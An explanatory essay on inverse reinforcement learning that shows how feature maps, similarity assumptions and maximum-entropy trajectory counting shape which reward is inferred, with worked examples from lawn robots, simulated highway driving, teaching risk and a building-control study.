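# How features, kernels and state metrics act as hidden assumptions in reward learning

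## Why a learned reward depends on what counts as similar

Reward learning infers a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from that person's demonstrations, corrections or choices, or from a reward that a designer wrote for another setting. Its best-studied branch is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses demonstrated behaviour in multi-step tasks. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000. Economists study almost the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields together.

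Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. This suits chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1. Nobody knows exactly what reward to write down for scrambling an egg, so inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

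People mostly want a learned reward for situations that the demonstrations did not cover. If a robot only had to repeat what it saw, copying the behaviour would be enough. A demonstration gives evidence about the situations in which somebody acted, so the reward for any other situation has to come from a rule about which situations are similar. That rule is usually built into the method before any data arrive, and the data seldom test it.

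### From behaviour to a reward

IRL describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition function τ, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s′), the number earned for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a delivery robot, the states might be the squares of a map and the actions the four directions.

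A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states and actions. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G(ξ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected return of the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value. A demonstration is a trajectory that the person produced.

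To get from demonstrations to a reward, the learner needs an assumption about how the person's behaviour depends on what the person wants. The simplest is that people act optimally. They don't, so many methods use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return:

P(ξ) = exp(βG(ξ)) / Σ exp(βG(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have produced. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. At β = 1, a route whose return is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that works one action at a time: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the expected return from taking that action and behaving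 optimally afterwards. The two versions can give different numbers, but in both the person errs, and errs less often when the error is costly.

### States that the demonstrations leave out

Suppose every state has its own reward r(s), unconnected to the reward of any other state. The learner looks for the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable. If no trajectory in the demonstration environment can reach a certain state, that state's reward appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the formula above. Changing it from -1000 to +1000 therefore leaves the probability of the demonstrations unchanged. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it to a posterior. If its prior treats the states as independent, its beliefs about the unreachable state's reward stay the same.

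Demonstrations give only partial evidence about a state that the person could have visited but didn't. Suppose there are two routes, a plain one with return 0 and one through an odd-looking square with return r, and the person takes the plain route ten times out of ten. With β = 1, the probability of those ten choices is about 0.94 if r is -5 and practically 1 if r is -50. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the square is not highly rewarding, but almost no evidence about whether it is mildly or extremely bad.

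More data of the same kind do not help. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much the best policy changes when the reward changes slightly. Changing the reward at an unreachable state does not change the best policy, so no number of trajectories can reveal the reward there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to continuous states and actions. Rewards that differ only where the expert's policy never goes lead to the same behaviour.

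One response is to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations and postpone choosing among them, as Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) do in *Offline Inverse RL*. But a robot facing an unfamiliar surface still has to act. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a rule that makes the choice by requiring every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited to fall short of the best available option by a fixed margin. This is sensible where experts could have visited those pairs and had a reason not to, but it is a poor guide to places they never had the chance to visit. In both cases, the designer sets the margin rather than learning it from the data.

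Most reward learning methods link the rewards of different states. They may do this through a list of features for each state, a kernel (a function that sets how closely the rewards of two inputs should vary together), a distance based on what each state leads to, or the internal workings of a trained neural network. Each of these is a similarity assumption, meaning a part of the method that forces two states, trajectories or responses to get equal or close rewards.

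### Pavement, grass, turf and flowers

A robot's feature map φ might describe every surface by two features, greenness and softness, each 0 or 1. The owner shows the robot that pavement is worth 0 and grass is worth -1. The robot then encounters artificial turf, which is green and hard, and a flower bed in early spring, which is soft and not green.

| Surface | Green | Soft | Shown to the robot | Reward on greenness | Reward on softness | Equal weights |
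|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Artificial turf | 1 | 0 | – | -1 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Flower bed | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | -1 | -0.5 |

All three rewards fit the data perfectly, but they differ on both new surfaces. A robot using the first would drive through the flowers to avoid the turf.

In general, the reward is w₁ × green + w₂ × soft. Pavement gets 0 whatever the weights are, so the pavement example doesn't constrain them. The grass example requires w₁ + w₂ = -1. Any pair of weights that satisfies this equation fits the data, including w₁ = 3 and w₂ = -4, which gives turf a positive reward. Greenness and softness are underspecified features, meaning that the robot records them but the data do not determine their weights.

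Equal weights look like the fair compromise, and a standard fitting procedure chooses them. Among the weights that fit, it picks those with the smallest sum of squares. If softness is instead recorded on a scale from 0 to 10, so that grass and flower beds score 10, the same procedure gives turf a reward of about -0.01 and the flower bed about -0.99. The change of units alone makes the robot avoid flower beds and almost ignore turf.

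A Bayesian learner does somewhat better here. If both weights (on the original 0-to-1 scale) have independent bell-shaped priors centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then after the two examples the posterior for turf has a mean of -0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. This makes the learner's uncertainty about turf explicit, so it could ask. But solely because of the decision to add up two features, the same posterior puts the *sum* of the rewards for turf and flower bed at exactly -1, with no uncertainty, even though nobody has shown the robot either surface.

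### When the environment changes

The problems so far came from missing data. Skalse and Abate remove that limitation by assuming that every state is reachable and that the learner observes the person's complete policy, as if from endless demonstrations. They prove that under the Boltzmann model, many rewards still produce exactly the same policy. Two rewards do so if and only if they differ by some combination of two changes.

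Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) - Φ(s) to the reward of every step from s to s′, for any function Φ of the state. This moves reward earlier or later along a trajectory, and the discount factor cancels the difference. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for the different states an action might lead to, while keeping their average the same.

This is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already shown that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive number. So in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations, every reward that the Boltzmann learner cannot rule out is as good as the true one.

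Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid whose edges wrap round. An agent that tries to go right ends up moving right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and likewise for the other directions. The following numbers fit their description. Reward A gives 1 for any move with a rightward component, -1 for any with a leftward component, and 0 for straight up or down. Reward B gives -1 for straight right, 2 for each rightward diagonal, 1 for straight left, -2 for each leftward diagonal, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both, since (-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left gives -1 under both, and trying to go up or down gives 0, so an observer could not distinguish A from B by any behaviour on that floor. If the floor is then dried, so that the agent moves where it intends, A rewards going right and B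 rewards going left.

Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a goal directly or through a midpoint, and we add γX to the reward for reaching the midpoint and subtract X from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel for an agent that discounts at γ. But if γ = 0.9 and the agent discounts at 0.95, the detour becomes 5 units worse when X = 100 and 5 units better when X = -100, so the choice of X can make either route the best.

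These are not freak cases. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, the maximum. If the transition function changes at all, even in a single state, then every group of rewards that the old behaviour could not separate spans the full distance of 1 in the new environment. Whatever the true reward is, something very unlike it fits equally well. A similar result covers learners that are wrong about the demonstration environment itself. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors" in the inferred reward. (Misspecification means that one of the method's assumptions is false; here it can be as small as a slightly wrong discount factor.)

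These worst-case theorems show that a bad reward can be among those that fit, not that a learner will pick it. Real learners may prefer simple rewards, which would steer them away from one as contrived as reward B. This preference helps if the true reward is also simple. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the true reward could be anything, no rule for choosing among the fitting rewards can guarantee the correct optimal policies, because every rule fails on some true reward.

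The learner therefore has to restrict the rewards it considers to a hypothesis space that contains the true reward. One restriction that works well is to let rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on where the action leads. This excludes reward B, and no two permitted rewards differ by S′-redistribution alone. Skalse and Abate's theorem about changed dynamics then no longer applies, though they caution that the overall picture stays "mostly unchanged", partly because forms of potential shaping remain possible.

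A feature map is a restriction of the same sort. Suppose the robot's owner doesn't mind turf but is very attached to the flowers, so the true rewards are 0 for pavement, -1 for grass, 0 for turf and -10 for the flower bed. No weights on greenness and softness give all four numbers. If the weights fit grass, getting turf right requires w₁ = 0, which gives the flower bed a reward of -1. Getting the flower bed right requires w₂ = -10, which gives turf a reward of +9. Whether a surface has flowers on it is a missing feature, meaning something the person cares about that the feature map does not record. The robot can't detect the problem from pavement and grass, because its weights still fit both perfectly.

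Better data can reduce the ambiguity. Demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify a reward that transfers. Villin and colleagues have the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates, and in their experiments this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so their guarantee would not apply to the owner of the flower bed.

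### No neutral similarity

Any useful measure of similarity assumes that some properties matter more than others. Satosi Watanabe's 1969 "theorem of the ugly duckling" shows that if every possible property counts equally, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that generalising from examples always requires a bias, by which he meant, as *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes him, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the examples.

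The four surfaces show why. A yes-or-no property divides them into those that have it and those that don't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible properties, including "green" and "green or not soft". Any two surfaces get the same answer on 8 of the 16, so grass shares as many answers with pavement as with turf. Turf seems more like grass than pavement does only to someone who accepts "green" as a proper property and rejects "green exactly when soft", which is true of grass and pavement but false of the other two.

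The robot therefore learns nothing about new surfaces if it gives equal weight to every property that could explain the owner's dislike. Four of the 16 properties hold for grass and not for pavement: green, soft, green and soft, and green or soft. The owner could dislike any of them. Two of the four hold for turf, so its estimated reward is -0.5. The same is true of the flower bed and of any other surface whose features differ from those of both pavement and grass, however many features the robot records.

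The standard reply to Watanabe's theorem, that some properties deserve more weight than others, is correct. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) takes the theorem to show that classifying anything requires a preference for some categories over others. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, makes the weighting adjustable with a "temperature" that controls how strongly shorter descriptions are favored. When the temperature is low, the shortest descriptions dominate and some things are more alike than others. When it is very high, length stops mattering and all distinct things are equally similar, as in Watanabe's theorem.

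But the reply leaves open where the weights come from. With enough weight on stripes, a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse. That weighting would be absurd for a zoologist but perhaps fine for someone choosing wallpaper. In reward learning, the weights should match what the person cares about, which is what the robot is trying to learn. The designer therefore has to guess part of the answer in advance by choosing what the robot records and in what units.

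## Highway driving from a list of features

A list of features is the simplest way to make that guess, and the classic example is a simulated highway driver. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some things drivers care about: keeping a safe distance, staying far from pedestrians, holding a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They admit they couldn't put a number on each of these, so they propose that the designer list what matters and the algorithm learn the trade-offs from a demonstration.

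### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng's feature map φ has k entries between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or touching another car, and they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s) = w\*₁φ₁(s) + … + w\*ₖφₖ(s)

The weights w\* are unknown, and their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between -1 and 1.

The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted totals of the features along the trajectories it produces:

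μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is the same weighted sum of these totals, V(π) = w\*·μ(π). Two policies with the same k totals therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are.

The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations. It then looks for a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of μ_E. Such a policy matches the expert's value to within ε:

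|V(π̃) - V(π_E)| = |w\*·(μ(π̃) - μ_E)| ≤ ‖w\*‖ × ‖μ(π̃) - μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The second holds for any w\* of length at most 1, so the learner never needs to find w\*.

Abbeel and Ng give two algorithms for finding π̃. The simpler one, the projection algorithm, keeps a point m, which starts at the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy, and moves it towards μ_E:

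1. Set the weights to w = μ_E - m.
2. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and compute its feature expectations μ′.
4. Draw the line through m and μ′, move m to the point on it nearest μ_E, and go back to step 1.

The point m is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of the policies found so far. The learner can achieve that average by picking one of those policies at random at the start of each trip, using the weights as probabilities, and following it for the whole trip.

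Suppose a driver on a two-lane road spends half of every trip in each lane. Measured as shares of time, μ_E is (0.5, 0.5). If the learner's first policy always keeps left, m is (1, 0) and the weights are (-0.5, 0.5). The best policy for those weights always keeps right, so μ′ is (0, 1). The line from m to μ′ passes through μ_E, so the algorithm stops after one round. The resulting car chooses a lane at random before each trip, with equal probability, and stays in it. It matches the driver's feature expectations exactly, even though the driver changes lanes on every trip and the car never does.

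With 15 features and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for estimated totals then requires about 19,000 trajectories for a 95% chance of ending up within 10 of the expert's value. Their experiments needed far fewer. On a 128-by-128 grid whose 64 square regions served as features, the learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more.

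### Five driving styles

For the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng built a simulator in which the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side, but it cannot brake. Five of the 15 features record which of these positions the car is in. The other ten record the distance to the closest other car in its lane, in car lengths, where 0 means a collision.

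One of the two researchers demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, which gave 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies for each style by inspection. They report that every chosen policy reproduced the demonstrated style. The table gives the share of time in collision and the weights behind each chosen policy.

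| Style | In collision: shown | In collision: learned | Weight: collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | -0.0767 | -0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | -0.0035 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.2340 | -0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | -0.0056 |
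| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | -0.1056 | -0.0051 | -0.0573 | -0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.1079 | -0.0001 | -0.0487 | -0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane: ignore all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0094 | -0.0108 | -0.2765 | 0.8126 | -0.5099 | -0.0154 |

Most of the weights make sense. The nice driver has a negative weight on collisions and its highest weight on the right lane. The exception is the middle-lane driver's weight on collisions, which is slightly positive even though this driver didn't care about other cars and ran into whatever was in the way.

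The algorithm's first step sets the weights to the difference between the expert's totals and those of the learner's policies so far, so a positive weight on collisions means that the earlier policies crashed a little less than the demonstrator did. The table fits this explanation, because the five position weights in every row add up to zero, within rounding. Shares of time always add up to 1, so the difference between two sets of shares must add up to 0, whereas weights that described a driver's actual preferences would not have to. If Abbeel and Ng used the projection algorithm here, the earlier policies were in collision 5.1% of the time, compared with 6.0% for the demonstrator.

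Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes the learned reward as a classifier that separates the expert from the learner's earlier attempts. In its example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, and the learner can't work out how. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from the learner, and a learner trained to collect them may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

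Abbeel and Ng's guarantees cover the policy but not the weights, and the policy was fine in their simulator. Reusing the weights in a different car, one with brakes, could cause trouble. The middle-lane driver's positive weight on collisions would be a small reason not to brake, unless the weights on near misses, which the published table omits, were even higher.

Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed how much a designer can change the result by stating in advance which features are good. Their simulator had three features, for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and their algorithm considered only rewards in which more of each is better. They compared it with the projection algorithm, first using demonstrations from a fast driver who was indifferent to collisions and had 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm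 matched that collision rate, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove just as fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second. When the demonstrator drove slowly and tried to crash, the projection algorithm matched the driver's 2.23 collisions per second and theirs had none.

The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad, which neither driver's behaviour showed. When a feature's effect is uncertain, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, their algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert.

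### A pedestrian who is not on the list

Using a list of features assumes that two trajectories with the same discounted feature totals are interchangeable, because every choice of weights gives them the same return, whatever else happens in them.

Suppose a car makes two drives in the right-hand lane, with the same traffic at the same distances throughout, but on the second it passes 20 centimetres from somebody walking along the edge of the road. All 15 features take the same values in both drives at all 1,200 samples, so no reward in the hypothesis space scores the first drive higher. The features leave out pedestrians, although Abbeel and Ng list staying far from them in their introduction as one of the things drivers care about. The omission did no harm on their simulated highway, where the only other road users they describe are cars.

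A careful demonstrator would not solve the problem. Suppose the demonstrator moves to the left lane whenever someone is walking on the right, and this takes up 5% of the discounted time. The learner then aims to spend 5% of its time in the left lane. A policy that does this only at other times, and drives close past every pedestrian, matches the demonstration perfectly. The demonstrator's behaviour contained evidence about pedestrians, but the feature map discarded it before learning started.

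Abbeel and Ng also list lane changes as a concern, and the coin-tossing car shows that lane totals do not measure them. They note that features can describe actions as well as states, so a designer could add lane changes, but only if they thought to. Because the totals are expectations, even more behaviours are interchangeable. A car that is in collision for 6% of every trip has the same collision total as one that drives 94 trips out of 100 without a collision and spends the other six entirely in collision. Since so many policies match the same totals, a learner also needs a way to choose among them, and maximum-entropy IRL, the subject of the next section, provides one.

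Linear rewards are still in use. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which deals with robots that ask people about underspecified features, allows the features to come from a designer, from training or from a large language model that reads a description of the task. In each case, the method assumes that a set of candidate features is available. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) learns the features along with the policy, because it is "not generally possible to ensure" that a given set can express the expert's reward. Its learned features worked well in the experiments, but this doesn't guarantee that they will work well on other tasks.

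### How graceful is the degradation?

Abbeel and Ng considered rewards that their features can't express. Suppose the true reward is R\*(s) = w\*·φ(s) + e(s), where the residual e(s) is the part the features miss, and let δ be its largest absolute value in any state. They write that the algorithm then "enjoys a graceful degradation of performance", with an extra loss of order δ.

"Of order" hides a constant, and here the constant is large. The value of a policy now has two parts, w\*·μ(π) and the expected discounted sum of the residuals. The first part differs between learner and expert by at most ε, as before. The second can be as large as δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1-γ) for each of them, and in the worst case it is positive for the expert and negative for the learner. Altogether:

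|V(π̃) - V(π_E)| ≤ ε + 2δ/(1-γ)

Syed and Schapire's guarantee for their own algorithm contains the same term, 2δ/(1-γ). At γ = 0.99, which Abbeel and Ng used for their grid, this term equals 200δ.

If the features are slightly wrong everywhere, the loss is small. A residual of 0.001 reduces a policy's value by at most 0.2, on a scale from -100 to 100. But suppose hitting a pedestrian has a reward of -1 and the same features as an ordinary state with a reward of 0. If the weights fit the ordinary state, δ is 1 and the bound is 200, which is vacuous because it is the full width of the scale. If the weights instead give both states -0.5, δ is 0.5 and the bound is 100. That is also vacuous if all true rewards lie between -1 and 0, because no two policies can then differ by more than 100.

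The actual loss depends on how much time the car spends in states with large residuals. At ten steps per second, hitting a pedestrian one second into the drive produces a loss of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.9, if the state lasts for a single step. If the car stays in that state permanently, the loss adds up to about 90. Matching the feature totals prevents neither outcome, because the learner can't distinguish the state from an ordinary one. "Graceful" is therefore a poor description of a single large error in a rare state, though it is fair for many small errors.

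### Teaching risk

A single worst residual is a crude summary of what a learner misses. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much of the true reward lies in directions that the learner cannot observe. They assume that the reward is w\*·φ(s) for features known to a teacher, with w\* scaled to length 1. The learner records only Aφ(s), where the matrix A may drop some features or blend several into one. The teaching risk is

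ρ = the largest value of w\*·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 with Av = 0.

A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in the features that doesn't affect what the learner records. The teaching risk is therefore the length of the part of w\* that the learner can't observe. It is 0 if everything that matters is visible and 1 if nothing is.

The lawn robot from the previous section recorded greenness and softness, but its owner cared about flowers. With flowers as a third feature, the owner's rewards correspond to weights of 0 on greenness, -1 on softness and -9 on flowers. The robot doesn't record flowers, so its teaching risk is 9/√82, or about 0.99. If it recorded softness and flowers but not greenness, the risk would be 0, because greenness has a weight of 0.

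If the learner exactly matches what it can observe of the teacher's feature expectations, the gap between their true values is at most ρ × ‖μ(π_T) - μ(π_L)‖, where π_T is the teacher's policy and π_L is the learner's. The second factor measures how far apart the two policies are in the full set of features. Both factors depend on the features' units. Recording flowers on a scale from 0 to 10 lowers the lawn robot's risk to 0.67 but makes differences in flowers ten times as large, so a value of ρ is hard to interpret without knowing the features' scale.

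Haug and colleagues illustrate the danger with five cells in a row, with rewards of -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. Since that cell's reward is 0, ρ is 1. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image moves left and alternates between the two worst cells. Starting positions are equally likely, so both policies pass through the middle cell equally often. A learner that matches what it can observe may therefore end up with either.

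An optimal demonstration teaches this learner poorly. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right performs worse than an optimal teacher, but limits how badly the learner can do. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is much better than ending up at the far end.

Haug and colleagues tested how performance varies with the risk by running the projection algorithm on grids with 100 features, using random rewards and random matrices A. Performance varied less as the risk fell, but it was often high even when the risk was fairly large, so the bound was usually far too pessimistic. Learners did best when γ was high, because with little discounting they only need to find some good region, even a distant one. That is reassuring for tasks with many acceptable outcomes, but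 less so for driving past pedestrians, where finding one good region does not make up for entering a terrible one.

In practice, the teaching risk is used to decide which feature to add next. In the experiments, a teacher who always added the feature that lowered the risk most did much better than one who added features at random. When a few cells had large rewards or penalties, the teacher using the risk usually chose one of those cells as the first feature. But this teacher has to know the true weights and what the learner can observe, so a designer who forgot about pedestrians can't calculate the risk of leaving them out. Noticing from the data that something is missing is a separate problem, which a later section covers using a robot arm as the example.

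### Wrong weights in a heated building

*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what happens when the features are wrong. In its simulated building, a "leader" sets the insulation and airflow of eight zones, and a "follower" then runs the heating and cooling according to a reward that the leader doesn't know. The leader infers this reward from the follower's behaviour, uses it to predict how the follower will react to new settings, and adjusts the settings accordingly.

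The follower incurs a penalty for each zone, equal to a weight times the squared temperature deviation. The weights are 0.1, 0.1, 8, 30, 8, 3, 5 and 3. The zone with weight 30 is a VIP office with no heating or cooling of its own. The researchers then gave the leader wrong models of the reward and recorded the leader's return, where closer to zero is better.

| What the leader assumes about the follower's reward | Leader's return |
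|---|---|
| Correct features, weights learned | -129.6 |
| No interactions between zones, although the true reward has them | -128.4 to -129.5 |
| Three least-exercised weights fixed at 1, 1, 1 instead of 8, 3, 8 | -129.9 |
| Five irrelevant features added | -130.9 |
| Two irrelevant features added | -131.8 |
| Three largest weights fixed at their true values | -141.4 |
| Follower's reaction ignored | -153.2 |
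| Exact true reward, including interactions | -155.8 to -171.4 |

Wrong features barely lowered the return here. However, fixing three weights at their true values lowered it more than fixing three at false ones, and a leader with the exact reward had the lowest return. These results, at the bottom of the table, are a reason to be cautious about what the return measures.

Kusaka and colleagues explain that the large weight on the VIP office produces very large gradients, which trap the exact method in a poor solution. Their method learns a smoother reward that is easier to optimise. When they lowered the weight from 30 to 20 or 10, the exact method improved considerably. The return therefore reflects how well the leader's search went, and a wrong reward can make that search easier. The samples are also small. The appendix text reports five random seeds per condition, but a caption gives three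 for the runs with wrong features.

The three false weights were harmless because they were on the three features that the follower's behaviour affected least, which the method was already suppressing. From the follower's behaviour, the method computes a matrix that measures how much the follower's choices change the discounted feature totals. Each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the size of the effect along one direction, which is a feature or a combination of features. The method discards any direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold, 0.01 in this task, because the data contain little beyond noise about it.

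The true weights on these preferences, 8, 3 and 8, make up a third of the total weight on temperature, but they had little effect because the follower's choices in this building seldom depended on them.

In a different building that could easily change. Suppose one of the rooms with a true weight of 8 has a new outside wall and ends up 3 degrees off. The true penalty is 8 × 3² = 72 per step, but the learned one is 9. Suppose also that the controller has to choose between heating this room and heating the zone with weight 5, which we assume was learned correctly. Under the learned reward, it would leave the room 3 degrees off rather than let the other zone drift by more than 1.3 degrees. Under the true reward, it should accept a drift of up to 3.8 degrees. The weight is just as wrong as before, but the error now affects which of the two gets heated.

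Villin and colleagues, whose learner chooses the environments for its demonstrations, generalize this with a bound on the loss in an environment. The bound multiplies the remaining uncertainty about the reward by a factor that is large when good behaviour there depends on directions the demonstrations gave little information about. For the three false weights, that factor would be small in the original building and large in the new one. If no training environment gives information about some direction, the bound includes a bias that does not shrink with more demonstrations. Kusaka and colleagues' leader sees the follower under many settings, all in the same building.

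Villin and colleagues also tested transfer on 1,000 unseen environments, after 100 demonstrations on small random tasks. They gave every state and action its own feature, so no feature was missing and the learner only had to find the right weights. When the training environments were all about equally different from one another, the worst-case loss of a reward learned in a single environment was more than six times that of a reward learned in actively chosen environments. When the differences were uneven, it was about twice as large. In both cases, the reward learned in a single environment also did worse than copying the expert's actions.

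## Counting similar trajectories as one option or as many

Many policies match an expert's feature totals, as the coin-tossing car does, and Abbeel and Ng offer no principle for choosing among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues choose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probability, among those that match the expert's totals. They aim to prefer one trajectory to another only where those totals require it.

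### From entropy to a formula

Let φ(ξ) be the sum of the features along trajectory ξ, and P(ξ) its probability. The entropy is -Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ). To maximise it while keeping the average features equal to the expert's, attach a multiplier to each feature, collect the multipliers in a vector w, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ξ) to zero. This gives log P(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) + constant, or

P(ξ) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·φ(ξ′))

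and the sum runs over all possible trajectories. This is the Boltzmann model again, with a reward that is linear in the features and with β absorbed into the weights. (If actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues also multiply by the probabilities of those outcomes. This is an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.)

The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the average log probability is the expert's feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. If taxi drivers use motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. At the best weights the two sets of totals agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies.

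Listing every trajectory would take far too long, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination and computes, for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from that state to the destination. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each state, which determines the expected features.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features counted miles by road type and turns by turn type. On 7,403 test trips, the model's most probable route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the real one. The fastest route by expected travel time shared 72.4%, and a rival model that chooses one turn at a time shared 77.3%. To save computation, the researchers summed over a class of reasonably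 good paths instead of all paths.

### What the sum counts

That shortcut matters because the result depends on which trajectories are in the sum and how many there are.

In the two-lane road example, a car that picks a lane at random at every step already spends half its time in each lane on average, so the maximum-entropy weights are zero and every sequence of lanes is equally probable. If the car picks a lane at each of 1,200 steps, there are 2¹²⁰⁰ sequences. Two of them contain no lane change, and a typical one contains about 600. The car is therefore practically certain to zigzag, even though no single zigzagging sequence is more probable than staying in one lane throughout.

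The sum Z(w) counts every trajectory as a separate option, however similar it is to another. This is a similarity assumption, separate from the feature list.

Ziebart and colleagues count it as a merit that the maximum-entropy model gives equally good routes equal probability. In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the model gives each a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn model gives one route 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two share a first turn and split its probability. On the way back from B to A, the branches come in a different order and the probabilities change. A model is hard to defend if the direction of travel affects how good a route looks. But if the two 25% routes differ by only one side street, a driver with no preference might well see two options and take the third route half the time, as the turn-by-turn model predicts.

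The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of a book by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Luce's choice rule assigns each option o a positive value v(o) and chooses it with probability v(o)/Σ v(o′). If v is the exponential of the reward, this is the Boltzmann model. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Debreu imagined a choice between recordings of a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, then added a recording of the same symphony under a different conductor. The extra recording shouldn't much reduce the probability of choosing the Debussy.

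*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a numerical example with buses. A traveller who doesn't care about colour takes a bus rather than a train 60% of the time. Offered three buses of different colours alongside the train, the traveller should still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Under Luce's rule, each bus has a value of 3 and the train a value of 2, so the train's share falls to 2/11, or 18%. Economists call this the duplicates problem.

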